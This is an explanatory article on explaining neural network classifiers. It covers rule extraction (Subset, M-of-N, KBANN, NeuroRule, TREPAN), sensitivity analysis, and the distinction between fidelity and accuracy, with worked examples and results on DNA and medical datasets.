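# Rule extraction, sensitivity analysis and attribution for neural network classifiers

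## What does it mean to explain a neural network's decision?

A neural network classifier is a mathematical function that assigns an input, such as a patient's test results or a loan application, to one of several classes. A training program sets the function's numerical parameters using examples with known classes. The trained network can classify new cases accurately, but reading its parameters rarely shows why it assigned a case to a particular class.

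Since the late 1980s, researchers have tried to explain neural networks' decisions in two ways. Rule extraction produces if-then rules, or a decision tree, that describe what a trained network does. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. It led to today's attribution methods, which score each input feature's contribution to a particular output. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers on rule extraction and dated the first method to 1988. They found many papers from the 1990s, followed by a decline and a recent revival. They suggested that the decline may be due to waning interest in neural networks.

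### From inputs to a class

Most of the early work concerned the multilayer perceptron, a network whose units sit in layers and each pass a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs through a nonlinear function. The input layer holds the features of the case. Every connection into a later unit carries a number, its weight, and each unit also adds a constant of its own, its bias. If a unit receives the values x₁ to xₙ over connections with weights w₁ to wₙ, and its bias is θ, it first computes

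z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + θ

*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) describes the bias as the unit's predisposition towards a high or low output before any signal arrives. The unit then passes z through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function. The usual choice is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A z of 0 gives 0.5, and a z of 1 gives about 0.73. With two classes, one output unit is enough. The predicted class is positive if the output exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when z is above 0.

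A network with a single such unit is small enough to check by hand. Take four yes/no inputs, a, b, c and d, each 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let

score = 2a + 2b + 2c − 2d − 3

The class is positive if the score is above 0 and negative otherwise. The case to explain is a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, d = 0. Its score is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the class is positive.

A network like this one, with no layer of units between its inputs and output, can only separate the classes with a flat boundary (a straight line if there are two inputs). A curved boundary requires at least one such layer, called a hidden layer. The hidden units combine the original features into new ones, and the output unit then separates the classes with a flat boundary in the space of those new features.

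Training adjusts a network's weights and biases to make the error on the known examples small. It uses the gradient of the error, which consists of its partial derivatives, one for each weight and bias. Each derivative is the rate at which the error changes as that parameter changes. The backpropagation algorithm computes these derivatives from the output layer back towards the inputs, and training then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The same calculus gives the derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs, which sensitivity analysis reports for smooth networks.

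All of this arithmetic can be inspected, but a network is still hard to understand. Craven attributes this partly to size, since a typical network of the mid-1990s already had hundreds or thousands of parameters. He also points out that hidden units make the effect of one feature depend on the others. A rise in blood pressure might push the output up for one patient and down for another, and no single weight represents this dependence. The hidden units also don't usually correspond to concepts that a doctor would recognise, because a concept may be spread over many units that each play a part in several concepts.

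### Why people wanted reasons

In the 1980s, the obvious comparison for neural networks was with expert systems, programs that reach conclusions by chaining together if-then rules, usually supplied by specialists. A physician using MYCIN, a 1970s expert system for treating infections, could ask how it had reached a conclusion and see the rules behind it. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed physicians about computer consultation systems and found that good explanations were their most important requirement. A trained network had no comparable rules to show, and Baron (1994), in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, counted this among the main drawbacks of networks in real applications.

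One early response was to build an expert system from a neural network, as Gallant proposed in *Connectionist Expert Systems* (1988). The network served as the knowledge base and could be built by training on examples. Baron describes a medical version whose units stood for symptoms, diseases and treatments, with a procedure that turned the weights behind a conclusion into an if-then rule. Zhou's *Rule Extraction* (2004) traces the field back to that procedure. Baron reports that doctors judged the rules reasonable, but this is weak evidence that the rules explained the network's decisions, because a medically sound rule can still misdescribe how the network reached its conclusion.

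Corbett-Clark (1998), in *Explanation from Neural Networks*, lists aircraft, power stations and credit assessment alongside medicine as fields where explanations matter, and notes that a refused credit applicant has a legal right to demand one. In safety engineering, the lack of guarantees limited how networks were used. Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, found no analytical methods for certifying networks, and observed that engineers typically restricted them to advisory roles, if they used them in safety-critical systems at all.

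These people want different things, so an explanation that satisfies one of them can be useless to the others. The refused applicant wants an account of one decision. An engineer who has to certify a controller wants to know how it behaves on every input it could receive. Craven adds scientific discovery, where someone reads the rules to learn about the disease and the network is only a means to that end.

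### Rules and influence scores

Suppose a network rejects a loan application. One explanation could be a rule, such as "if the applicant has missed two payments and earns under 20,000, refuse." Another could be an influence score for each input, perhaps −0.5 for the missed payments, −0.2 for income and +0.1 for years in the same job. If the rule is correct, meeting its condition is enough for refusal, but the rule doesn't show how close the applicant came to approval. The scores show the direction and relative size of each input's influence, without giving a condition under which the refusal would stand.

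Baron's survey treats rule extraction and sensitivity analysis separately and presents sensitivity analysis as a way to learn about the function a network implements. Corbett-Clark wrote that sensitivity analysis is useful for insight but does not explain why a network assigns a particular case to its class, so he considered rules the most suitable form of explanation.

I would not lean too heavily on that verdict, one might say on his behalf, since his own thesis supplies the counterweight.

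Corbett-Clark argued that rules that test one input at a time are intrinsically poor at describing the boundaries that networks generate. If a network weighs income against debt, its boundary is slanted, and it takes many such rules to approximate it in small steps. A long list of rules explains little, and he put the acceptable maximum at about a dozen.

An explanation in any form can be global, describing the model's overall behaviour, or local, accounting for its output on one input. In *The truth is in there*, Tickle, Golea and colleagues (1997) made the same distinction between how a network arrives at a specific result and all the knowledge it contains. For the four-input classifier, a global explanation has to account for all sixteen possible inputs, while a local one only has to explain why a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, d = 0 is classified as positive.

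Rules and influence scores can each explain either the network as a whole or a single decision. A full set of rules is global, and the one rule that applies to a given patient is local. An influence score can likewise describe one patient or be averaged over thousands, but if a feature raises the output for half the patients and lowers it equally for the rest, its average score is zero even though it affects every patient's output.

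Many local and global explanations are surrogates. *Local & Global Features Explanation for Global Rule Extraction* (2022) defines a surrogate as an approximation, such as a rule set or a decision tree, that explains a complex model. The terms "global" and "local" need some care in older texts, because Craven uses them differently. His "local" methods extract rules unit by unit and then combine them into a description of the whole network.

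### The 1995 taxonomy

By 1995 there were enough methods that Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle proposed a taxonomy for them. *The truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) describes its purpose as providing a basis for systematic comparison. The taxonomy has five dimensions, and most later surveys have used at least part of it.

Extracted rules can take several forms. A propositional rule joins yes/no conditions with "and", "or" and "not". An M-of-N rule applies when at least M of N listed conditions hold, so "at least two of these three symptoms" replaces three separate "and" rules. Oblique rules test a weighted sum of inputs against a threshold, which suits slanted boundaries, and fuzzy rules use graded terms such as "high" and "low". More expressive forms need fewer rules, but each rule is harder to understand.

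Methods also differ in how much they use the network's internals, which the taxonomy calls translucency. A decompositional method turns individual units and their weights into rules, then combines those rules. A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and learns rules from its outputs. Eclectic methods fall in between, using the internals but producing rules that map inputs directly to outputs. El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that later surveys mostly classify papers by this dimension.

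Portable methods work on any network, while others need a particular architecture or a special training regime. Duch, in *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, lists this as a separate point of difference between methods. A method that needs special training is no help with a network already in use.

Extracting rules can also require a lot of computation. Craven points out that a finite set of if-then rules can exactly describe any network with discrete inputs and discrete output classes. But with n yes/no inputs, there are 3ⁿ possible "and" rules to search, because each input can appear as it is, appear negated, or be left out. That makes 81 candidates for four inputs and almost 3.5 billion for twenty. Zhou cites a proof that extracting rules from a network is in many cases NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently. The same holds for learning rules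 directly from the data.

The last dimension, the quality of the rules, has four measures:

- Accuracy is the share of test cases that the rules classify correctly.
- Fidelity is the share of test cases on which the rules give the same class as the network.
- Consistency holds if rules from different training sessions classify the test cases alike.
- Comprehensibility is usually a count of the rules and of the conditions in each.

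The count is only a proxy, since a short list of rules can still be hard to understand. El Mekkaoui and colleagues add a fifth measure, the share of inputs to which a rule or rule set applies. They call it completeness, though it is more commonly known as coverage. Without it, a rule that matches the network perfectly on 5% of inputs could score well while leaving the other 95% unexplained.

### When accuracy and fidelity part ways

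Accuracy and fidelity sound like two names for being right, but they compare the rules with different things. Zhou writes h(x) for the true class of a case x, N(x) for the network's class and R(x) for the class that the rules give, in slightly different notation:

fidelity = 1 − Prob[R(x) ≠ N(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Prob[R(x) ≠ h(x)]

The two can differ only if the network makes mistakes. In this invented example, it misclassifies only case 4, and three rule sets are candidate descriptions of the network.

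| Case | True class | Network | Rule set A | Rule set B | Rule set C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| 2 | positive | positive | positive | positive | negative |
| 3 | negative | negative | negative | negative | negative |
| 4 | negative | positive | positive | negative | positive |
| 5 | negative | negative | negative | negative | negative |
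| Accuracy | | 80% | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| Fidelity | | | 100% | 80% | 80% |

Rule set A reproduces the network's mistake, so it has perfect fidelity and the same accuracy as the network. Rule set B corrects the mistake, which lowers its fidelity. Rule set C keeps the mistake and adds another, yet it has the same fidelity as B. In general, the accuracy of the rules can differ from that of the network by at most the share of cases on which the two disagree. If the network is 80% accurate and the rules have 80% fidelity, the accuracy of the rules can be anywhere from 60%, as with C, to 100%, as with B.

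Zhou argues that the best rule set depends on its purpose, and that the field had not clearly separated two purposes. Someone who wants an accurate and readable classifier, and uses the network only as a tool for getting one, should prefer B and ignore fidelity, while someone who wants to know how the network works should prefer A and ignore accuracy. For the second purpose, rules that outperform the network are a bad sign, because they cannot be an account of what it does. Several research groups had reported such rules, often as a success.

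Corbett-Clark had made a related complaint six years earlier. He wrote that most extraction methods guaranteed no fixed relationship between the rules and the network, which made them new learning algorithms based on a network rather than explanations of it. Fidelity is therefore the first measure to check when the aim is explanation, but even a perfect score can mislead, because two models can assign the same class to every input and arrive at it in different ways.

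## How can rules be read from a network's weights?

A unit that is always either fully on or fully off behaves like a rule. Its weights and bias determine which combinations of inputs switch it on, and an algorithm can write those combinations as if-then conditions. Decompositional methods do this for every hidden and output unit and then combine the results. Most of these methods assume that every unit's output is near 0 or near 1, as Towell and Shavlik (1993) state in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*. A sigmoid unit meets this assumption only when its weighted sum is well away from zero.

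### Searching for combinations of weights

A unit is on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds its threshold, which is the bias with its sign reversed. In the four-input classifier, the weights of a, b, c and d are 2, 2, 2 and −2, and the threshold is 3.

Towell and Shavlik's version of the basic search, Subset, begins with the positive weights and looks for sets whose sum exceeds the threshold. A single weight of 2 is too small. Any two of a, b and c give 4, and all three give 6. Subset then checks whether the negative weights could cancel the surplus. With only a and b on, the surplus is 1 and d would subtract 2, so the rule needs the extra condition "not d". With a, b and c all on, the surplus is 3 and d makes no difference. The search ends with four rules for the positive class:

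- if a and b and not d
- if a and c and not d
- if b and c and not d
- if a and b and c

Together, the rules match the network on all sixteen inputs. The case a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, d = 0 satisfies only the first rule.

The signs of the weights reduce the number of "and" rules to search. If input a has a positive weight, turning it on can only help to switch the unit on, so "not a" never belongs in a rule for the positive class. Each input is either in the rule or out of it, which gives 2ⁿ candidates for n inputs instead of 3ⁿ, or about a million for twenty inputs. But the number still doubles with every added input. Even a more efficient search can't avoid the problem if the rule set itself is enormous. For example, a unit that switches on when at least ten of its twenty inputs are on needs 184,756 separate "and" rules.

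Practical versions limit the search. In 1988, Saito and Nakano searched over a whole network's inputs but allowed at most four conditions per rule. Towell and Shavlik note that this still produced more than 400 rules for one of the network's 23 outputs. Subset instead limits how many sets of weights it collects at each unit, so it can miss some of the combinations that switch the unit on. Krishnan's COMBO method, which Corbett-Clark reviews, sorts the weights first and searches more efficiently, but its search still grows exponentially.

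Fu's KT algorithm, from *Rule generation from neural networks* (1994), performs a similar search and also looks for combinations that switch a unit off. KT gives each hidden unit a temporary symbol and later replaces it with the conditions from that unit's rules. Suppose hidden unit h₁ is on if a and b are both true, h₂ is on if c is true and d is false, and the output is on if either hidden unit is. Substitution gives two rules that mention only inputs: "if a and b" and "if c and not d". If the output needed both hidden units, substitution would combine every rule for h₁ with every rule for h₂, so ten rules for each would become a hundred.

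KT then shortens its rules by dropping conditions until accuracy on the training data changes significantly. Corbett-Clark reports that KT's rules were more accurate than those of C4.5, a standard decision-tree program, on a dataset of iris flowers and equally accurate on datasets for hepatitis and thyroid disease.

### Grouping similar weights

The four rules for the small classifier are correct but repetitive, and they hide something simple. Since d is either 0 or 1, −2d equals 2(1 − d) − 2, and 1 − d is 1 exactly when "not d" is true. The score can then take a different form:

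score = 2 × (number of true conditions among a, b, c and not d) − 5

This is above 0 when at least three of the conditions are true. One M-of-N rule, "3 of {a, b, c, not d}", replaces all four conjunctions without changing any classification.

Towell and Shavlik kept finding patterns like this in Subset's output, so they designed an algorithm that looks for M-of-N rules directly. The idea is that inputs with nearly equal weights are interchangeable, so the algorithm can count how many are on and ignore which ones. Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, an earlier paper, illustrate it with a unit Z that has seven inputs, A to G, and a threshold of 10.9. The weights of A, C and F are close to 6, and those of the other four are close to 1. The algorithm has six steps:

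1. **Group.** Merge the closest weights into clusters until no two clusters are within 0.25 of each other. Unit Z gets two clusters, {A, C, F} and {B, D, E, G}.
2. **Average.** Give every weight in a cluster the cluster's mean. These are 6.1 and 1.1 for unit Z.
3. **Eliminate.** Drop clusters that can't affect whether the unit is on. All four small weights add up to 4.4. With one large weight the total is 10.5, still below the threshold, and two large weights reach 12.2 without any help. The small cluster never matters, so it goes.
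4. **Retune.** Freeze the remaining weights and retrain only the biases, using a steeper sigmoid that is closer to a step.
5. **Write.** Turn each unit into a weighted rule. Z is on if 6.1 × (number true of A, C, F) exceeds 10.9.
6. **Simplify.** Remove the weights and threshold where possible, which leaves "2 of {A, C, F}".

A looser form of elimination runs each training example through the network with one cluster switched off at a time, then drops any cluster that isn't needed for any example. A dropped cluster could still be needed for an input combination that is missing from the training data.

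Simplification can produce more than one rule. Towell and Shavlik give the example of a unit that is on when 5.1 × (number true of B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true of X, Y, Z) exceeds 10. This becomes three rules, because the unit is on if two conditions from the first group are true, if all three from the second are true, or if one from the first and two from the second are true. If the algorithm would need more than five rules, it leaves the weighted rule as it is.

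Grouping links makes the search much faster. Towell and Shavlik estimate that their algorithm's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links per unit, while Subset's grows exponentially.

### Building rules into the network first

The M-of-N algorithm was part of a larger system, KBANN, which Towell and Shavlik describe in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*. KBANN builds a network that reproduces an expert's rules and trains it on examples. Extraction then turns the trained network back into rules. The purpose is to correct the expert's rules, which can be incomplete or wrong.

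KBANN turns each conclusion in the expert's rules into a unit. For the rule "A if B, C, D and not E", it gives the links from B, C and D a weight of 4 and the link from E a weight of −4. It sets the threshold at (P − ½) × 4, where P is the number of conditions without a "not". Here P is 3, so the threshold is 10. If every condition holds, the weighted sum is 12, which is 2 above the threshold, and the logistic function gives an output of 0.88. If one condition fails, the sum is 8 and the output is 0.12. If several rules lead to the same conclusion, KBANN gives each rule its own unit, because otherwise half the conditions of one rule and half of another could together switch the conclusion on.

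KBANN then adds links with weights close to zero between neighbouring layers, so that training can pick up features the expert left out. Because the hidden units start with a meaning, the extracted rules can use the expert's terms, provided training leaves those meanings more or less intact. Towell and Shavlik found that it usually did, but they warn that if a network lacks terms it needs, training will change the meanings of existing ones, making the labels on its rules misleading.

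They also restrict the M-of-N method to networks built in this way. A network trained from random weights has no such labels, and there is little reason to expect its weights to fall into neat groups. Thrun made a broader criticism in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995): a single hidden unit doesn't usually stand for a clear concept, so a rule for that unit has no natural interpretation. Thrun also pointed out that requiring networks to be built with extraction in mind would exclude most existing networks.

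### Results on two DNA tasks

Towell and Shavlik tested their methods on two problems from molecular biology. The first was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. They had 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 nucleotides long, and used four inputs per nucleotide, 228 in all. The initial rules, taken from the biological literature, rejected all 106 sequences and so were right half the time. The second was to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts superfluous DNA out of a sequence. The initial rules classified 61% of the 1,000 examples correctly.

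They trained on nine tenths of the examples, tested on the rest, and repeated this with different splits. On promoters, the M-of-N rules were not significantly less accurate than the networks, and they were significantly more accurate than the rules from Subset, C4.5 and two systems that combine expert rules with examples without extracting anything from a network. On splice junctions, they could test only one of those two systems. It, the M-of-N rules, C4.5 and the networks did not differ significantly in accuracy, and Subset was much less accurate.

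The rule sets differed more in size. Subset produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. The M-of-N method produced nine rules from a promoter network that had about 3,000 links and was trained on all the examples. One applies when at least two of three particular nucleotides are in place and none of certain others is. But five of the nine contain weights and thresholds, and Towell and Shavlik call the rules "somewhat murky".

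The expert's rules included several about the twist of the DNA helix, but the extracted rules did not include them. A system that revises rules directly, without a network, also dropped them, which suggests that the twist mattered less in these data than the biologists had thought.

Towell and Shavlik also measured fidelity, on the training examples, and separated the cases that the network classified correctly from those that it got wrong:

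| Task | Method | Agreement on all cases | When the network was right | When the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions | Subset | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions | M-of-N | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Promoters | Subset | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters | M-of-N | 99% | 98% | 10% |

(The last row can't be exactly right, since an overall figure can't be higher than both of its parts, but the drop on the network's errors is far too large for that to matter.)

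The overall figures look good because the networks made few mistakes on their training data. On those mistakes, the M-of-N rules usually gave a different class from the network, so they usually can't explain why it misclassified a sequence.

### Pruning the network before extraction

Rudy Setiono and Huan Liu took another route. They didn't need an expert's rules, and they made the search manageable by removing most of the network before they extracted anything. Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995), in *NeuroRule*, built this into a system for finding classification rules in databases. (An unrelated system from 2026 has the same name.)

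Their main example uses invented records of people with nine attributes, including age, salary and commission. Group A contains people under 40 with salaries between 50,000 and 100,000, people aged 40 to 59 with salaries between 75,000 and 125,000, and people 60 and over with salaries between 25,000 and 75,000. Everyone else is in Group B. The system divides numbers such as salary into ranges and codes them as yes/no inputs, 86 in total.

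During training, NeuroRule adds to the error a penalty for large weights, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero. It then removes links whose weights are small enough, retrains the network, and repeats this until accuracy would fall below a chosen level, 90% in these experiments. In the example, 17 of 386 links and three hidden units remained.

Next, the system simplifies the hidden units' outputs, which can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. It groups nearby values and replaces each group with its average, checking that the network stays accurate enough. One unit ended up with three possible values (−1, 0 and 1), another with two (0 and 1) and the last with three (−1, 0.24 and 1). This gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations, few enough to list in a table with the network's output for each. Three short rules covered all the combinations that led to Group A. The system then found which inputs produce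 each hidden value and substituted them into these rules. One resulting rule required an impossible combination of age codes, so the researchers discarded it.

The remaining four rules, with Group B as the default, were equivalent to the definition that had generated the data. C4.5 needed 18 rules for the same problem. On a harder definition that also involved education, NeuroRule produced five rules for Group A. When Lu and colleagues applied them to 10,000 new records, two were always right, and the other three were right for 78% to 92% of the people they placed in Group A.

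These tests favor rule extraction because short rules generated the classes. With real data, a hidden unit can still have too many inputs after pruning. *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting* (Setiono, 1997) treats such a unit as a small classification problem. Each of the unit's grouped values becomes an output of a new subnetwork with its own hidden layer. The method trains and prunes the subnetwork, extracts rules from it, and splits any of its hidden units that still have too many inputs.

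For splice junctions, Corbett-Clark reports that pruning cut the network from 1,220 weights to 16, and that the method extracted 16 rules as accurate as the network. The other problem was to tell a metal cylinder from a rock by its sonar echo, using 60 measurements for each of 208 echoes. Pruning cut that network from 186 weights to 15, and eight rules were about as accurate as the network. Setiono and Liu, in *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, also report that their rules preserved the accuracy of the original networks, and that they were about as short as those from decision trees.

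### Do the rules describe the same classifier?

Corbett-Clark criticizes decompositional methods in particular for the loose link between their rules and the network, because these methods replace sigmoids with steps and change the weights, with unknown effects on the function the network computes. He cites a proof that a network of sigmoid units can compute some yes/no functions that a network of step units with the same layout cannot.

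Replacing a network's sigmoids with step functions can change the class it predicts. Suppose two hidden units each have a weighted sum of 0.2 after adding the bias, and the output unit is on when their outputs add up to more than 1.5. The logistic function turns 0.2 into 0.55, so the hidden outputs add up to 1.1 and the class is negative. With step functions, each hidden unit outputs 1, so the total is 2 and the class is positive. If the weighted sums had been 5 instead of 0.2, the sigmoids would have output 0.99 each, and the class would have been positive in both versions.

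The four-input classifier avoids this problem only because it has no hidden layer. The class it assigns depends on whether the score is above or below zero, and a step function preserves that exactly. With hidden units, the size of the error depends on how often they take intermediate values, and errors can build up from layer to layer.

This part of the objection applies less to Setiono's method, which keeps several levels for each hidden unit. Corbett-Clark acknowledges that the method doesn't use step functions and that it checks performance on the training data while pruning and splitting. But it does alter the weights drastically. After pruning, the splice-junction network had about 1% of its original weights. The rules may describe that small network well, but they may not describe the original network, which had 1,220 weights.

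Accuracy, the usual defence of extracted rules, is good evidence that they are useful classifiers but much weaker evidence that they describe the network, because two equally accurate classifiers can make different mistakes. Towell and Shavlik found no significant loss of accuracy with M-of-N rules, and Setiono's rules were about as accurate as his networks. But in the fidelity table above, the M-of-N rules disagreed with the network on most of its errors, which suggests that the problem arises in practice. NeuroRule may not even preserve accuracy, since its pruning can continue until accuracy on the training data has fallen to 90%, and Lu and colleagues say that their networks were more accurate before pruning.

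The point is clearer when the rules outperform the network. Towell and Shavlik tested artificial problems with 432 possible inputs, starting from expert rules that they had deliberately damaged. In all but one of the variants they report, the M-of-N rules needed fewer training examples than the network to classify every input correctly. They attribute this to accidental correlations that the network had picked up through many low-weight links, which extraction deleted. Deleting those links helps anyone who wants a better classifier, but the network was still using them, so a description without them leaves out part of how it reached its decisions. This supports Zhou's warning about rules that outperform their network.

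Corbett-Clark accepts that KBANN, as a system for correcting expert rules, does not need to match its network exactly. Towell and Shavlik also acknowledged the gap, writing that there is no way, except by copying a unit and all its links, to limit how the rules will differ from a reasonably complex network. I think the objection defeats the claim that these rules explain the original network, but they may still be good rules, and the objection mostly fails to show otherwise.

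One way to make extracted rules match a network is to change the network before extracting them. In *Computational Intelligence Methods for Rule-Based Data Understanding*, Duch, Setiono and Żurada describe MLP2LN, which gradually makes the sigmoids steeper during training and pushes every weight towards −1, 0 or 1. The units end up as nearly step functions, so the rules can be read directly from the weights. These rules match the final network, but a user who already relies on an ordinary network would have to replace it or accept rules that describe a different network.

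Another approach is to measure the error that translation introduces at each unit. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) extracts formulas in a logic whose truth values range from 0 to 1, so its units needn't be fully on or off. If a unit doesn't correspond directly to a formula, the algorithm tries every way of splitting it into two-input units and keeps the closest match. It scores each match as λ = e^(−MAE), where MAE is the average absolute difference between the two outputs over a finite set of input values. A λ of 1 means the outputs are identical on that set, and an average difference of 0.1 gives about 0.90. The scores show where the translation is poor, which the methods of the 1990s rarely did. However, small differences at many units can still add up and change the predicted class.

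For networks of ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) avoids the approximation by rewriting each unit exactly. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) treats rule checking as a formal decision problem: whether a rule, extracted by any method, holds for the original network on every possible input.

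## How can rules be learned by questioning a network?

Pedagogical methods learn rules only from a network's outputs, so they work with any architecture and don't require hidden units to be close to fully on or off. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, the model for several later methods.

TREPAN outputs a decision tree, a flowchart in which each internal node tests the input and each leaf gives a class. Each path from the top to a leaf is an if-then rule. Since every input ends at exactly one leaf, the rules cover all inputs and never contradict each other.

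### Growing a tree from queries

Ordinary decision-tree programs, such as C4.5, start with labelled examples. They choose the test that best separates the classes, divide the examples by its outcome, and repeat this in each branch. TREPAN differs by replacing the true classes with the network's, mistakes included, and by generating new inputs as needed and running the network to label them. Each such run is a query, and Craven and Shavlik call the network an oracle because it can classify any input.

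Suppose a node lies below the tests "over 60" and "has chest pain". Only inputs that pass both tests can reach it, so TREPAN generates only such inputs. It draws each feature's value from that feature's own distribution in the training data, leaving out values that the path excludes. For numerical features, it first smooths the observed values into a continuous distribution.

The test at a node can be an M-of-N rule. TREPAN finds the best test of a single feature, then adds conditions one at a time, either keeping M the same or raising it by one, as long as each change separates the classes better. For the four-input classifier, the search could go from "a" to "2 of {a, b}", then to "2 of {a, b, c}" and "3 of {a, b, c, not d}". A tree with this last rule as its only internal node matches the network on all sixteen inputs, while a tree that tests one feature at a time needs nine internal nodes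 to do so.

Most tree programs finish one branch before they start the next. TREPAN instead expands the leaf with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity)

TREPAN scores each leaf as reach × (1 − fidelity) and expands the leaf with the highest score first. Reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those inputs on which the tree agrees with the network. Suppose 40% of inputs reach leaf A, where fidelity is 90%, and 10% reach leaf B, where it is 70%. At the remaining leaves, the tree and the network always agree. A scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 and B scores 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. TREPAN expands A first, although the tree is less faithful at B, because A accounts for more of the total disagreement. If A's two new leaves score 0.025 and 0.003, TREPAN expands B next.

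When Craven grew trees one whole level at a time instead, their fidelity was about the same. Dancey, Bandar and McLean (2007), in *Logistic Model Tree Extraction From Artificial Neural Networks*, likewise call the difference between the two orders negligible once the tree is fully grown and pruned. The main benefit of the original order is that the user can stop at any number of nodes.

TREPAN also stops splitting a leaf when nearly all the inputs that reach it probably belong to one class. If every input so far has had the same class, the number needed to settle the matter is

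n = z²(1 − ε)/ε

where ε is the share of exceptions that the user will tolerate and z depends on the required confidence. For 5% exceptions and 95% confidence, z is 1.645 and n comes to 52. A single exception among them keeps the leaf open for splitting.

### Results on four datasets

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most one hidden layer. The tasks were to diagnose heart disease (303 patients), recognise promoters (468 DNA sequences), recognise stretches of DNA that code for proteins (20,000 examples), and infer a US Congress member's party from their votes (435 members). They limited trees to 15 internal nodes and used at least 1,000 examples and queries to choose each split. For comparison, they trained C4.5 and ID2-of-3, a tree program with M-of-N tests, directly on the data. The percentages below are for test cases.

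| Measure | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: network | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy: C4.5 | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy: ID2-of-3 | 74.6% | 83.5% | 90.9% | 87.8% |
| Accuracy: TREPAN | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| Fidelity: TREPAN | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than the other trees on every dataset, and the differences were statistically significant except on promoters. They also had the fewest internal nodes. But an M-of-N test can list many conditions, so the number of conditions is a fairer guide to how much a person has to read:

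| Average size | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes: C4.5 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
| Nodes: ID2-of-3 | 15.7 | 12.6 | 66.0 | 19.2 |
| Nodes: TREPAN | 11.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| Conditions: C4.5 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
| Conditions: ID2-of-3 | 48.8 | 47.5 | 455.3 | 77.3 |
| Conditions: TREPAN | 20.8 | 23.8 | 36.0 | 20.8 |

By that count, TREPAN's trees were far simpler than C4.5's for protein coding, about the same for heart disease and voting, and twice as long for promoters.

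The promoter trees are also the weakest as explanations. They matched the true classes more often (87.6%) than they matched the network (85.7%). Two classifiers that are usually right will often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated. With accuracies of 90.6% and 87.6%, unrelated mistakes would still give 0.906 × 0.876 + 0.094 × 0.124, or about 81% agreement, and the promoter trees were only about five points above that. For heart disease, the same calculation gives 72%, far below the measured 94.1%, so that tree had captured much of the network's particular behavior. Craven attributes the promoter result to the networks giving significant weight to many of the 57 positions in the sequence, which a small tree can't represent.

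In his thesis, Craven allowed TREPAN's trees up to 31 internal nodes and added two harder problems. Fidelity across the six problems ranged from 89.1% to 96.8%. On one of the new problems, predicting the stress in English words from their spelling, an improved ID2-of-3 trained directly on the data was significantly more accurate than TREPAN (85.3% against 83.9%). Craven attributes this largely to the limit on tree size.

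### What queries add, and where they mislead

A decision-tree program that has only training data quickly runs short of examples. If nine tenths of the 303 heart patients, about 273, are used for training, four even splits leave about 17 at each node. The next test then depends heavily on which 17 are in the group. TREPAN can generate as many more inputs as are needed at that node, so its lower tests rest on as much evidence as its first.

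Craven tested the value of queries by switching them off. On heart disease and promoters, fidelity without queries often fell as the trees grew, and on word stress it was lower than with queries. Queries made little difference on voting or on protein coding, where training data was plentiful.

On the sixth problem, diagnosing faults in telephone lines, however, queries lowered fidelity from over 95% to 89.3%. Craven attributes this to TREPAN choosing each feature's value separately, even though many features of a telephone line depend on each other. In a hospital dataset where 10% of patients are under five and 30% of patients smoke, the same procedure would make 3% of its queries about smokers under five. The network would still assign these impossible patients a class, and the tree would use nodes to reproduce those classifications.

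To reduce the problem, TREPAN re-estimates the distributions at each node from the training examples that reach it, but this made almost no difference to fidelity in Craven's tests. Drawing every value with equal probability did worse on three of the six problems, but Craven notes that it is reasonable for someone who wants the description to hold equally well everywhere, including on inputs that rarely occur. *TabKD* (2026), a method for imitating a model without its original data, is designed to make queries that cover combinations of features, on the hypothesis that covering each feature separately misses important decision rules.

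*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) keeps TREPAN's general approach but generates inputs differently. It fits a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to the training data. Features vary independently within each cluster, but separate clusters can capture relationships between features. For example, one cluster can represent small children, who don't smoke, and another adults, who might. At each node, the algorithm calculates how much of each cluster lies within the limits set by the path, picks a cluster in proportion to that amount, and draws values inside those limits. An older method, born-again trees, generated inputs from the whole distribution and discarded those that didn't reach the node. If one input in 1,000 reaches the node, collecting 1,000 takes about a million attempts.

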